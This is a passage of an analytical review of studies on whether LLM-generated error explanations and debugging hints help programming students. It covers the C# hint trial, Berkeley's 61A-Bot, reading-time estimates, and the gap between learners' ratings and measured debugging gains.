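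Heickal and Lan call their results associations because only failed submissions triggered feedback. Researchers could still fairly compare students who failed a problem at least once if each student kept the same condition throughout a lab, because the first failure comes before any hint for that problem. But the paper describes random assignment "at the submission level". If each failed submission was randomized separately, students who failed more often had more chances to get a hint, and a simple comparison would mix the effect of hints with the effect of failing repeatedly.

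Test cases brought no reliable gain. About a quarter of them were wrong, so even the teacher's correct program failed them, and another tenth did not expose any fault. Even valid test cases were not associated with fewer later submissions. A test case shows students that their program is wrong but not why, and Heickal and Lan suspect that beginners lack the debugging skills to find the cause.

### A C# course with hints switched on and off

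Zhou and colleagues' trial measured how students did both with and without GPT-4 hints. Its 257 first-semester students could attempt 141 optional C# tasks in 14 modules, usually one module per week. Everyone saw the standard compiler messages. In the first half of each module, 129 randomly chosen students also got a GPT-4 hint when their code did not compile, but no one got hints in the second half.

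Each hint had three parts. In one example, the first part identified a missing semicolon in the line "int a = 2*b", the second told the student to add one at the end, and the third stated that every C# statement must end with a semicolon. The third part was meant to help students avoid similar errors later, and the withdrawal phase tested whether it did.

The table shows how the hint group differed from the control group after adjusting for pre-course test scores. Differences in shares and scores are in percentage points.

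| Outcome per student | Hints on | Hints off |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | +2.8 (p = 0.061) | +1.6 (p = 0.324) |
| Score of last submission | +2.9 (p = 0.041) | +1.6 (p = 0.402) |
| Wheel spinning | −2.5 (p = 0.032) | +1.9 (p = 0.196) |
| Tasks with a break of two hours or more | −3.5 (p = 0.050) | −1.2 (p = 0.543) |
| Tasks that took unusually long | −9.8 (p = 0.002) | +1.3 (p = 0.645) |
| Tasks with unusually many submissions | −1.4 (p = 0.307) | +2.9 (p = 0.113) |
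| Time from first to last submission | 33 s shorter (p = 0.209) | 43 s longer (p = 0.214) |
| Submissions per task | 0.38, direction unclear (p = 0.363) | 0.46 more (p = 0.242) |

The direction of the last result is unclear because the published table gives 0.381 more submissions with hints on, while the simulation the researchers ran as a check gives 0.439 fewer. One of the two probably has the wrong sign.

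Students with hints on did modestly better on most measures. Wheel spinning fell by 2.5 percentage points, a relative reduction of more than a quarter. The predicted rate without hints was 8.6% for a student who scored zero on the pre-test and lower for better-prepared students.

Only the reduction in unusually long tasks remains significant after correction for testing eight outcomes, and that measure looks faulty. A task counted as unusually long for a student who spent more time on it than 75% of the class, so on average students should exceed the limit on about a quarter of tasks. But the published coefficients imply that a typical control student exceeded it on more than half. Until someone explains the mismatch, the result deserves less weight than its p-value would normally justify.

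The analysis also probably covers fewer than 257 students. Zhou and colleagues compared the two groups' pre-test scores with a Mann–Whitney test and report U = 4441 and p = 0.121. If all 257 students had taken the pre-test, that value of U would give a p-value far below 0.001. The reported p-value is possible only if roughly 180 to 200 students took it. The main analysis adjusts for pre-test scores, so it must have excluded the other students unless the researchers filled in their missing scores.

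The estimated gains were larger on the most challenging tasks. With hints, students solved 9.7 points more of these tasks (p = 0.059), scored 5.9 points higher on their last submission (p = 0.013) and had an 8.0-point lower rate of wheel spinning (p = 0.080). The estimated reduction in wheel spinning was three times as large as for all tasks, but it missed significance because there were fewer challenging tasks and the results varied more. Zhou and colleagues take the lack of significance as a sign that hints do less for wheel spinning when tasks are hard, and suggest reasons such as cognitive overload, but there may be no such weakness.

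### Did the gains last?

Almost all the measured benefits disappeared once the hints were turned off. Zhou and colleagues made 16 comparisons for this phase, eight on all tasks and eight on challenging ones, and only one was significant. In that comparison, the hint group took unusually long on fewer of the challenging tasks (p = 0.028). Even if the hints had no lasting effect, 16 independent comparisons would produce at least one significant result more than half the time.

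For some outcomes, the data are too imprecise to show that the benefit ended. The 95% interval for the last submission's score runs from about 2 points lower to 5 points higher, which includes the full gain of 2.9 points from the first phase. The evidence that the benefit ended is stronger for wheel spinning, where the estimate moved from 2.5 points in favour of the hint group to 1.9 points against it. That change is about 2.3 times its standard error, assuming the two estimates are independent.

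This was also an easy test of lasting learning, because students moved from the half with hints to the half without them within the same module, usually in the same week and on the same topic. If they had learned something general about compiler errors, it should have shown up here before it did in an exam months later. But students who knew the hints would soon return had little reason to prepare for working without them.

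Maciej Pankiewicz and Ryan Baker, two of Zhou's co-authors, had earlier reported more hopeful findings in *Navigating Compiler Errors with AI Assistance* (2024), a study of novices who got GPT-4 hints in Polish. Results for the six most common compiler errors were mixed while hints were available, but the hint group did better than the control group on five of the six after the hints were turned off.

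The two papers almost certainly describe the same trial. The course, modules, model and prompt all match. Zhou and colleagues also explain their results by citing the 2024 paper's finding that fewer than 10% of submissions had compiler errors. But they do not say that the trial is the same or discuss why the two analyses differ.

The choice of outcome probably accounts for much of the difference. Pankiewicz and Baker looked at how students dealt with particular compiler errors, while Zhou and colleagues looked at whole tasks. If a student makes five submissions on a task, fewer than half a submission would fail to compile on average, so avoiding every compiler error would save less than half a submission. The 95% interval for the number of submissions extends about 0.8 either way, which is too wide to detect such a saving. Novices could have become better at fixing missing semicolons without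 solving noticeably more tasks.

The samples also differ. Novices have the most to learn from a hint about a semicolon, and averaging over the whole class could hide a gain among them. Zhou and colleagues adjusted for pre-test scores, but that only removes differences in preparation between the groups. To find out whether novices gained more, they needed to estimate the effect of the hints separately for students with low and high pre-test scores.

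The hints were off in the second half of each module, where the problems were more complex, so a student's performance in the two halves is not directly comparable. Comparing the hint group with the control group on the same tasks avoids this problem. But novices may show the benefit of earlier hints only when a task is hard enough to produce errors, which might explain why the hint group's advantage appeared late.

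Chance is another possible reason. If the hints had no lasting effect and each of the six errors were a coin toss, the hint group would do better on at least five of them 11% of the time. The pattern is more persuasive than that suggests, because the exception makes sense. The five errors were simple syntax errors. The sixth error's message ends "are you missing a cast?", which C# prints when, for example, a program tries to store a decimal number in a variable meant for whole numbers. A cast converts a value from one type to another. Adding one is only sometimes right, because changing the variable's type may be better. Students can learn a fixed rule about semicolons from a hint, but to fix this error they have to work out which repair suits the program.

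An earlier trial also found a lasting benefit. In *Large Language Models (GPT) for automating feedback on programming assignments*, Pankiewicz and Baker (2023) gave students hints from the older GPT-3.5, and the students rated them positively. According to Zhou and colleagues' summary, students who had received the hints continued to solve tasks faster after the hints stopped. Zhou and colleagues suggest that their own students, many of whom had never programmed, were less able to absorb the feedback. This is plausible, but the lasting gains in the 2024 analysis were among novices.

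### Homework, labs and projects at Berkeley

*61A-Bot* (Zamfirescu-Pereira, Qi and colleagues, 2024) describes a GPT-4 assistant used in a large introductory course at the University of California, Berkeley. Students could get its help with homework but not with labs or projects. The assistant reads a student's code and replies with a sentence or two of advice. It can also use up to three earlier hints and the changes the student made after them. Students could request a hint in their code editor or when they ran the course's automatic tests. Over two semesters, more than 2,000 students made 105,689 requests.

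The university's ethics board did not allow the researchers to give the bot to only some students, so they compared spring 2024, when everyone had it, with earlier spring semesters. Students between the 20th and 80th percentiles of completion time finished identical homework problems 25% to 50% faster. On the second homework, the time by which 60% of students had finished fell from 34 minutes to 21.

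Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues describe the reductions as 3 to 9 standard deviations. That standard deviation measures how much completion times varied across only three past semesters. It is a poor guide to how much a class might differ for other reasons, such as the spread of ChatGPT.

The researchers' best argument that the bot caused the change is that students did not finish the first few labs any faster. If the class had been unusually strong or had relied on ChatGPT for everything, it should have finished the labs faster too. The argument is good but not conclusive, because students do labs in groups and may be more willing to consult ChatGPT when doing homework alone than when they have classmates to ask.

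Homework questions on the course forum also fell, from 0.34 per student in spring 2023 to 0.09 in spring 2024. Most of that 75% drop may reflect an unusually talkative class in spring 2023. Students in autumn 2022, long before the bot, asked 0.14 homework questions each, and the drop from that level to spring 2024 is less than 40%. Autumn students tend to be better prepared, though, so this comparison is imperfect too.

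Students rated about 27% of the hints in the usable data. They called 70% of these helpful, but reported that the problem was solved in fewer than half of those cases, or about 32% of all rated hints. They called another 20% of the rated hints incomprehensible, misleading or wrong.

The evidence on unaided work is mixed. Students finished projects, for which the bot was not available, 10% to 20% faster than earlier classes. But they took longer than earlier classes on lab 8, one of the few later labs that had stayed the same over the years. One possible explanation is that students do the lab on each topic first, then the homework with the bot's help, and then the project. Anything they learn from the bot can therefore help with the project but comes too late for the lab.

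Alternatively, students may have come to depend on the bot. New topics bring unfamiliar errors, and students who had been getting hints might have had less practice at tackling those alone. In the survey, students often asked for the bot in labs as well. The evidence is weak both for dependence (one slow lab) and for learning (two faster projects). A random withdrawal phase like the one in the C# course would test both much better.

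### A chatbot and a later exam

Nie and colleagues measured how AI help during an online course affected a later exam, though their tool was a general chat window with GPT-4, not an explanation attached to each error. From the fourth week, they gave access to 3,581 randomly chosen students and told them about it by email. Another 2,250 had no access. Nine days later, everyone could take an optional exam with five programming problems.

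Offering the chatbot reduced participation. In the group with access, 44.1% took the exam, compared with 48.4% of those without it, and the gap was significant after correction for multiple tests. Fewer students with access finished their homework in the final week. Since only 14% of them had used the chatbot before the exam, much of the effect must have come from the offer itself. Perhaps some students read about what GPT-4 could do and lost interest in learning to program.

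Among students who took the exam, those with access to the chatbot scored 87.0% on average and those without scored 86.1%. Most students with access did not use the chatbot, so this small difference could understate the benefit for those who did. Using a statistical model, Nie and colleagues estimate that the chatbot raised its users' scores by 6.8 percentage points.

That estimate depends heavily on how well the model adjusts for the missing students. About one in eleven students who would otherwise have taken the exam skipped it after the offer. If those students would have averaged 77%, their absence alone would explain the difference between 86.1 and 87.0. This is plausible, since 77% is only half a standard deviation below the average. The lower participation is a firmer finding than the higher scores because it rests directly on random assignment.

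The same risk applies to error explanations. A course that checks only the students who sit the final exam will overlook anyone the tool discouraged from practising and anyone who would have dropped out without it. The C# tasks were also optional, and Zhou and colleagues averaged each student's results over the tasks they attempted. If the hints persuaded weaker students to attempt harder tasks, their averages would fall even though they were learning more.

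### Why courses show gains that timed tasks do not

Sample size explains part of the contrast. Santos and Becker found a significant time saving from GPT-4's messages on only one of six programs, but their groups were small. In Moraru and colleagues' experiment, the 95% interval for the effect on the fix rate extended 19 percentage points either side of the estimate. With 2,000 people in each group, it would extend about 3 points. Trials in large courses can therefore detect gains that a small experiment would miss, including some too small to matter.

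A one-third reduction in attempts is not small, however, and it may be partly due to counting attempts instead of seconds. Suppose a student with standard messages needs four more attempts of 30 seconds each, or two minutes in total. With LLM explanations, the student needs 34.8% fewer attempts, or 2.6 on average, but spends an extra 16 seconds reading before each one, so the total is still two minutes. Wang and colleagues' result and the lack of a clear time saving in Dublin could therefore both be right.

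Fewer attempts can be valuable even if they don't save time. A student who reads for a minute and then makes one deliberate change probably gets better practice than one who makes four guesses, and may be less discouraged. But a teacher who wants shorter queues at the help desk needs to know how long students take to fix their errors.

The Berkeley results are harder to reconcile with the timed tests, because homework times fell too. But the two groups did different work. Participants in Dublin usually fixed their short programs within a few minutes, so a hint could save them little time. A homework problem can keep a student stuck for an hour when no tutor is available. Berkeley's largest savings, more than 30 minutes, were among students between the 50th and 80th percentiles of completion times, who had more time to save than the fastest half of the class.

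Students in courses also work on their own code and already know what it is meant to do, so a hint about one line may be all they need. None of these trials separated this advantage from the others. A researcher could do so by giving students explanations of the same error in their own program and in a classmate's.

The largest time savings come from Berkeley's comparison between semesters, which is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. The C# trial used random assignment and measured time, and its result is closer to those of the timed tests. With hints on, students took an average of 33 seconds less per task after the first submission (95% interval from 84 seconds less to 18 seconds more).

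## Why a correct explanation may not speed up the repair

Artser, Karol and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Debugging Skills with AI-Powered Assistance*, gave 20 engineering students a debugging assistant inside their code editor, and only 8 of them used it. The assistant works on Kotlin programs that fail a test. It finds or generates a corrected version of the student's program, compares the two, and marks a few lines with breakpoints, which pause the running program so that the student can inspect its variables. Each breakpoint comes with a short explanation. On 32 student programs, 90% of the breakpoints the tool suggested matched ones that two of the researchers had picked by hand.

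The researchers think most students ignored the assistant because they knew little Kotlin and got caught up in syntax errors during the 90-minute session. Breakpoints could not help these students until their programs ran.

A learner who uses an explanation to repair a program must open and read the explanation, find the relevant code, choose and make a change, and check the result. The explanation can save time at some of these steps but add time at others.

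| Step | Possible saving | Possible cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the explanation | A web search | Noticing it, clicking, waiting | Counts of use, but no test of the reasons |
| Read it | Decoding jargon | Many more words | Eye tracking for standard messages, only an estimate for LLM explanations |
| Find the place | Searching the file | Searching the wrong part of it | Suggestive results from few people |
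| Choose a change | Working out the rule | Digging out the answer, comparing options | Timed tests that varied several things at once |
| Make the change | A little typing | Pasting over one's own code | Mostly conjecture |
| Check it | Reasons to compare with the code | Judging the advice as well | Tests with AI-written code, not error messages |

### Help that nobody opens

In an early prototype by Artser and colleagues, the explanations were always visible, and students complained that they covered the code. The researchers changed the design so that an explanation appeared only when the student moved the mouse over a breakpoint, but students in the classroom found it unclear that they had to do this.

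Showing help automatically doesn't guarantee that anyone reads it. In *An Eye for AI*, Alakmeh, D'Angelo and Fritz (2026) tracked the eyes of 35 professional and student developers while an AI tool suggested code. The developers never looked at about half of the suggestions. They looked at the rest for 0.9 seconds on average, long enough to read three or four words of ordinary prose, and left more than three quarters of those suggestions unused.

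Those suggestions arrived while the developers were busy writing. Someone stuck on an error has more reason to read an explanation, and so is less likely to ignore it. Unopened help also cannot explain the results in Dublin, because students there had the message in front of them from the start.

### The time it takes to read

People read error messages and find them hard to read. In *Do Developers Read Compiler Error Messages?* (2017), Barik, Smith and colleagues tracked the eyes of 56 software engineering students as each tried to fix ten faults in a Java library, with five minutes per fault. Fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot, last longer on average when a text is harder. The students' fixations averaged 419 milliseconds on error messages and 394 on source code, compared with 275 for ordinary English prose in earlier research.

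Depending on the task, 13% to 25% of participants' fixations were on the error messages. One message, "The method get() is undefined for the type Queue<E>", takes only two or three seconds to read once, but it received 14% of the fixations for its task. In a two-minute repair, that would be about 17 seconds, so participants must have gone back to it repeatedly. A short message can therefore take longer to use than its length suggests.

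The more often participants returned to a message, the less likely they were to fix the fault (p < 0.0001). But the number of returns explained only a small part of the difference between success and failure (R² = 0.16). Participants may also have reread messages because they were stuck, rather than the reverse. The study is good evidence that standard messages are hard to read, but it does not show that easier messages would have prevented many of the failures.

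Barik and colleagues suggest that part of the difficulty comes from switching between English and code within one sentence. GPT-4's explanation of "#const" has the same mixture. It is 127 words long, counting its headings and the copied GCC message but not the lines of code, compared with 21 words for the handwritten message.

Brysbaert, in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words per minute. Most fall between 175 and 300. At those speeds, the two messages would take this long to read once:

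| Reading speed | Handwritten | GPT-4 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 words per minute | 4.2 s | 25.4 s | 21.2 s |
| 238 words per minute | 5.3 s | 32.0 s | 26.7 s |
| 175 words per minute | 7.2 s | 43.5 s | 36.3 s |

Students fixed the "#const" program 39 seconds faster with the handwritten message than with GPT-4's. The extra words in GPT-4's message would account for about two thirds of that gap for an average reader and nearly all of it for a slow reader. Brysbaert also found that people read more slowly in a second language, and some of the Dublin students may have been reading in one. GPT-4's message also contains nine lines of code, compared with two in the handwritten one, and these take time to read.

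The estimate assumes that students read the whole message, but Santos and Becker suspect that some stopped after the copied GCC line. Reading all of GPT-4's message takes about 30 seconds longer than reading GCC's six words, yet the median repair with GPT-4's message was five seconds shorter. Students who read it all and finished in the median time must have saved about 35 seconds at later steps. Eye tracking could show how many students read the whole message.

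Reading probably doesn't explain the whole difference on the other programs either. If GPT-4's messages were all about this long, the extra reading would account for between 37% and 77% of the handwritten messages' lead on the four programs where they did better.

### Finding the place and choosing a change

When a compiler reports an error in a misleading location, almost everyone can miss the right repair. *Visual Cues in Compiler Conversations* (McCabe, Söderberg and colleagues, 2022) also describes misleading locations. In one task of their eye-tracking study, Barik and colleagues deleted a method, a named piece of code, from a parent class on which two other classes depended. The compiler reported the method missing from those two classes. Of the 54 participants with a recorded result, 49 added the method to the two classes, four ran out of time, and one put it back in the parent class.

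Almost everyone succeeded when the message gave the correct location and repair. For a missing colon, Java's message stated that a colon was expected after a particular word, and 50 of 55 participants fixed the program.

An LLM explanation could have pointed to the parent class, but only if the tool had sent the model that part of the code. Given only the message and the two dependent classes, the model might well have recommended the same wrong repair in friendlier language. The study used only standard messages, so it did not test this.

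A hint can also identify the right place in the code without giving enough information to choose a change. In interviews about Artser and colleagues' prototype, five students found generic hints such as "Check if this value is correct" insufficient. A beginner who could tell whether the value was correct might not need the hint. The researchers made the explanations more detailed, but the eight students who used the assistant in class rated the explanations' clarity at only 3.25 out of 5. Four students in the pilot requested a chat window where they could ask for clarification.

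GPT-4's "#const" message has the opposite problem. It contains the answer but surrounds it with other material. The instruction to use "#define" comes at the 57th word, compared with the 20th in the handwritten message. At an average reading speed, the extra words take only nine seconds to read, which cannot alone explain a 39-second gap. But GPT-4 also offers a second way to define a constant, so the student has to choose between them. It then prints the entire corrected program, and the student has to find the changed line, whereas the handwritten message puts the old and new lines close together. These differences could plausibly explain the rest of the gap.

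Some errors stay hard to fix even after a good explanation because the difficulty is in the program's logic. Casafranca (2025), in *Enhancing Developer Comprehension of Error Notifications through Visual Aid*, describes a Java program that gives a variable a value only if a condition is true. The compiler reports that the variable might not have been initialized. An imaginary programmer gives it a value at the start, which causes a second error because the variable can be assigned only once. He then removes the condition, and the program compiles but no longer does what he wanted.

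The right repair is to add a value for when the condition is false. An explanation can point out the missing case, but the value depends on the program's purpose. Santos and Becker argue more broadly that language models only "explain the already difficult problem in a more approachable manner". Their argument fits errors like this one better than "#const", where finding the right word completes the repair.

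### Making the change and checking it

Typing the repair is usually the quickest step. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) measured the size of students' repairs to AI-written C programs with small planted bugs. When students responded to the first bug in a session by editing the code, the median change was four characters. An explanation that includes a complete corrected program saves very little typing on a repair of that size, and a student who pastes in the whole program may overwrite correct work.

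Checking can take longer when a learner follows an explanation, because the learner has to verify both the program and the advice. Pădurean and colleagues studied how students handle wrong AI output in an introductory course at the University of Auckland. The 917 students described a task in words, and GPT-4o-mini wrote the program. If the program passed hidden tests, the system added a small bug before showing it to the student. If it failed, the student saw it unchanged. Students could edit the code or send the model a new prompt.

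After a planted bug at the start of a session, 68% of students edited the code first, and the first response solved the problem 90% of the time. When the model's own program was wrong, only 45% edited the code first, and the first response solved the problem 51% of the time. The system planted bugs only in programs that already worked. This selects for students whose prompts were clear and leaves them less to repair, so the researchers don't conclude that planted bugs are inherently easier.

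It is still encouraging that most students in the study could repair slightly wrong AI output when they were warned that the model made mistakes and had a failed test to work from. A learner given a false explanation of an error message may have neither the warning nor the test. The learner may also leave checking to the homework system, as Kimmel and colleagues' students did when they kept submitting to find out what was still missing.

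*Explainable Automated Debugging via Large Language Model-driven Scientific Debugging* (Kang et al., 2023) tested whether explanations help people judge a repair. The paper's tool, AutoSD, has a language model propose a cause for a bug, test the idea by running the program in a debugger, and draw a conclusion before writing a patch. The record of these steps is the explanation. Fourteen students and six professional developers each judged six Python patches, three with an explanation and three without.

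Participants took about as long with the explanations as without them. They judged more accurately with explanations on seven of the twelve bugs and less accurately on two. Five of the seven were among the six bugs from real software, including both in that group with incorrect patches. But only about five people judged each patch under each condition. If explanations made no difference, a split at least as uneven as seven to two would occur about 18% of the time, so the improvement could be due to chance.

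The two declines had different causes. On one bug, the participants who answered incorrectly had accepted AutoSD's wrong reasoning without much scrutiny. On the other, the explanation was reasonable, but it made participants more cautious, and they wanted more information before deciding.

### From maker to evaluator

Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2024), in *Ironies of Generative AI*, offer a broader reason why AI help may not save time. Drawing on decades of research about pilots, air traffic controllers and factory operators, they argue that automation shifts people from producing work to evaluating it. Evaluating is demanding because people who have not done the work know less about its current state. Simkute and colleagues also blame interruptions, disrupted working habits, and automation's tendency to make easy tasks easier and hard tasks harder.

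Santos and Becker use this argument to interpret their results. But most of Simkute and colleagues' evidence about programming comes from tools that write code. In one study they describe, programmers using GitHub Copilot failed to complete tasks more often than programmers using ordinary autocomplete, and were no faster when they succeeded. One reason was that they had trouble debugging code they had not written.

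A learner who reads an explanation of an error usually still has the program they wrote, which should make the advice easier to judge. In Pădurean and colleagues' survey, about 64% of students agreed that they understood their own code better than AI-written code, and fewer than 6% disagreed. The interruption also matters less, since the error has already stopped the learner's work. The argument that AI tools turn makers into evaluators applies more strongly when the tool supplies a complete corrected program, because the learner must then inspect code they didn't write.

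The claim about hard tasks does not fit the trials of error explanations well. In the C# course, the estimated gains were larger on the most challenging tasks. In Dublin, GPT-4's largest estimated saving was on the program with the missing brace, an error GCC had completely misdiagnosed. Few of these differences are statistically reliable, but they are in the opposite direction from what we would expect if explanations mostly helped with easy errors. Kang and colleagues' experiment doesn't fit well either, since its participants had more to evaluate but took no longer.

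The argument is more convincing about practice, since a learner who only approves or rejects a diagnosis gets less experience of making one.

### When an explanation is worth reading

An explanation saves time only if it spares the learner more work than it creates. Suppose that it takes r seconds to read and is right with probability p. A right explanation saves s seconds of searching and thinking, and a wrong one wastes w seconds. The average saving is

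p × s − (1 − p) × w − r

An explanation as long as GPT-4's 127-word "#const" message takes 32 seconds to read. If such explanations are right 95% of the time and a wrong one sends the learner on a ten-minute search, wrong explanations add an average of 30 seconds per error. A right one then has to save about 65 seconds to offset both the reading time and the wrong explanations. A 21-word explanation would have to save only 37 seconds, as would a long one if a quick test exposed wrong advice within a minute. With both changes, the required saving is about nine seconds.

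The figures for accuracy and wasted time are invented, but the formula shows why the same tool can help with one error and hinder with another. The possible saving, s, is small for a message such as "missing semicolon" and large for one that names the wrong line, as with the missing quotation mark in Moraru and colleagues' experiment.

Explanations have the most potential to help when the compiler's message is misleading, but they may also be wrong most often in those cases. If the compiler reports the wrong location, the model has to find the fault from the code and may fail. A teacher who wants to know whether a tool saves time therefore needs its accuracy on misleading messages, since most of the errors in an overall average will be easy ones.

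### Remedies with measured results

The evidence is strongest for shorter, structured messages. The handwritten messages in Dublin all followed one pattern, modelled on the Rust compiler's. A line beginning "Error:" named the problem, and the relevant code came next. One or more sections headed "Help:" or "Note:" then suggested a change or supplied a fact. This structure could be worth copying even if part of the students' gain in speed came from the expert's knowledge of each fault.

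The evidence for shortening explanations alone is weaker, since Moraru and colleagues' 25-word explanations did not significantly improve repairs. Those explanations were also hints, so programmers had less to read but had to work out more of the repair themselves.

The layout of an error message can affect how well people fix the error, even when no LLM is involved. *The Impact of "Cosmetic" Changes on the Usability of Error Messages* (2019) reports an online experiment with three visual redesigns of one error message from a tool for building user interfaces. The redesigns substantially improved people's understanding of the error and their success in resolving it. This is one of the few studies of presentation that measured repair as well as comprehension, though results from a single message are weak support for general advice.

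Another approach is to draw the explanation on the code. *How Developers Visualize Compiler Messages* (Barik, Lubick and colleagues, 2014) argued that code editors give people too little visual help in explaining errors to themselves. Casafranca tested paper mock-ups with arrows, colours and symbols connecting the parts of the code involved in an error. For the uninitialized variable, the drawing shows one branch that assigns a value and another that does not, so the reader does not have to match a paragraph of text to separate lines.

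The experiment divided 28 software engineering students between the drawings and ordinary red underlining, and asked them to explain six Java errors. With the drawings, 68% of the explanations were rated good or excellent, compared with 29% without them. Students who saw the drawings were also more confident in their explanations, but they did not consistently do better on a later recall task. The published paper has blank placeholders where its main test statistics should be, so the results need to be replicated before anyone builds a tool based on them. The students also did not repair the original errors, and a drawing that helps someone explain an error may still leave them unsure how to fix it.

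None of these experiments varied only the length of an LLM explanation or only the position of its answer. A researcher could test the effect of position by moving the corrected line to the top of the messages from Dublin and changing nothing else.

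## Why ratings can rise without better debugging

Learners never see how long the same repair would have taken without the explanation, so they can't tell whether it saved time. They have to rate it on what they can notice, such as how easy it was to read, how friendly it sounded, how much work it left them and whether the program now runs. All of these can improve while debugging stays the same.

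### Easy to follow, easy to overrate

The best-known evidence comes from physics teaching. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) compared lectures with active classes in two introductory courses at Harvard. They randomly divided 149 students into two groups for two consecutive classes. One group had an active class on forces in balance and then a lecture on fluids, while the other had a lecture on forces and then an active class on fluids. Everyone got the same handouts and solutions. In the lectures, students listened while the instructor solved the example problems as smoothly as possible. In the active classes, students first tried to solve the problems in small groups.

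After each class, students rated how much they felt they had learned and then took a 12-question test. They scored 0.46 standard deviations higher after the active classes, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 68th percentile. But they rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations lower.

Psychologists use "fluency" to mean how easily people take in information, and people can mistake it for understanding. Deslauriers and colleagues cite an experiment in which students watched a five-minute video of a lecturer who either spoke fluently or mumbled and avoided eye contact. Students who saw the fluent version expected to remember more, but they recalled no more than the others. In their own study at Harvard, 15 of the 17 students interviewed found the active classes disjointed, and 16 found the lectures more enjoyable and easier to follow.

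In the Harvard data, students who agreed that "the instructor was effective at teaching" also reported more learning. Once the researchers took that answer into account, the type of class no longer made a significant difference to how much students felt they had learned. The researchers interpret the answer as a measure of fluency, but a student who feels they learned a lot will naturally call the instructor effective, which weakens this evidence.

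GPT-4's explanation of an error resembles the lecture because it takes the learner smoothly through a solved problem. A learner who follows every sentence may feel able to fix the next similar error, whether or not they can. The analogy is limited because the active classes gave students carefully chosen problems and then the solutions, whereas a learner struggling with a cryptic compiler message may learn nothing.

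Students' reactions to active teaching have varied in other studies. In a survey reported in *Instructor facilitation mediates students’ negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 67.5% of students in classes with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in classes with little. That matches the Harvard result, but the classes may have differed in other ways. In *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge* (Allen and Baughman, 2016), the active version of a workshop was associated with more knowledge and confidence, but not with higher satisfaction. In *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, a randomised trial, medical students felt they learned more in the active sessions.

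The medical researchers suggest that advanced students may be better at judging their own learning. The Harvard data fit this idea, because the feeling of learning matched test scores more closely among students who already knew more physics (p < 0.05). If the same is true of programming, the least reliable ratings come from beginners, whom most of these tools serve.

Code comments, the plain-language notes that programmers leave in their programs, are closer to error messages. In *The effect of comments on program comprehension*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 20 computer science students as they read 12 pieces of Java code with and without comments. Up to 23% of fixations were on the comments, although most students read the code first. Students rated the comments positively for clarifying complex code, but the effect on their performance ranged from a 30%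 decrease to a 34% increase, depending on the piece of code. The comments also did not consistently make the code seem less difficult.

Those two figures are the extremes of 12 estimates from a small group, so chance probably exaggerates them. Even so, comments may plausibly help with one program and hinder with another, while readers form a single favourable opinion of comments in general. A learner who rates an AI tool at the end of a term may likewise form one favourable opinion of explanations that helped in some cases and hindered in others.

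### Hints that ask for some thought first

If easy reading raises ratings, extra effort should lower them. *Reflection-Satisfaction Tradeoff* (Choi, Phung and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two randomised trials in an online Python course for master's students at the University of Michigan. Students could request debugging hints from GPT-4 and rate each one as helpful or unhelpful. The researchers added short questions that asked students to reflect on their problem, but they could leave the answers blank.

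The first trial had 34 students. One group saw a question before each hint, another saw it after rating the hint, and a third saw no questions. Students who saw the question first rated 54.0% of hints helpful, and those who saw no questions rated 61.0% helpful. The difference among the three groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.796). The questions had no clear effect on repairs either. The next submission solved the problem after 23.1% of hints in the question-first group, 18.8% in the question-after group and 22.0% in the group with no questions (p = 0.861).

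In the second trial, everyone saw a question before the hint, and 64 students requested at least one hint. The "open" version asked what the bug might be, and the "directed" version also asked how the bug affected the program and how to fix it. Students who got the directed version rated their hints as helpful less often (p = 0.017) but were more likely to write a possible fix (p = 0.002). The two groups did not differ significantly in how often their next submission succeeded (p = 0.769) or in how many submissions they made (p = 0.312).

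Choi and colleagues conclude that better reflection lowers satisfaction, because reflecting is hard work. They cite earlier research in which mental load accounted for about a quarter of the variation in students' satisfaction with online learning.

The trials support this claim less firmly than the p-values imply. The 381 ratings in the second trial came from at most 64 students, but the test treated each rating as independent, even though some students rate more generously than others. A correlation of only 0.1 between ratings by the same student would raise the p-value from 0.017 to about 0.05. The directed question also produced better reflection partly because it alone asked for a fix. Students who answered it were no more likely to explain why the error occurred (p = 1.000).

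The lower ratings may have been accurate. A student who has already worked out a likely fix gains little from a hint that repeats it. One student in the first trial called a hint correct but useless because it described what they had already realised. In the second trial, GPT-4 also received the students' answers, so the two groups may have got different hints.

The first trial was too small to rule out a sizeable effect on performance. Compared with no question, the 95% interval for the next submission's success rate runs from about 15 percentage points worse with the question first to 17 points better. Nearly everyone eventually got full marks, and the researchers did not test students later without hints, so it is unknown whether the extra thinking taught them anything. A toolmaker who chose between the two questions by counting thumbs-up clicks would have dropped the directed one without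 any evidence that it was worse for debugging.

### Courtesy and relief

A friendly tone can also improve a learner's opinion of a message. In Moraru and colleagues' experiment, tone was the only quality on which the short explanations scored significantly higher in both skill groups. Learners who like a message's tone may also rate its clarity and usefulness higher. Testing this would require changing the tone without changing the content, which none of the trials of LLM explanations did.

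Relief at having fixed the program can also raise a rating, but it probably matters less. It can affect the ratings of every message, so it can explain a gap between two messages' ratings only if one message led to more repairs. In Moraru and colleagues' experiment, the fix rate was 12 percentage points higher with an explanation. Even if success added a full point to someone's rating on a five-point scale, the extra fixes would raise the explanations' average rating by only 0.12 points.

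### Guessing how much time a tool saved

Professional programmers can also be wrong about whether a tool has made them faster. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI tools. Most of those who used AI worked in a code editor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

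The developers took 19% longer to complete the tasks with AI. They had predicted that it would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

The developers knew how long each task took because they had reported the times themselves. But each of them did a given task only once, either with AI or without it, so they had to imagine how long it would have taken the other way. Students are in the same position when a survey asks whether AI feedback saved them time.

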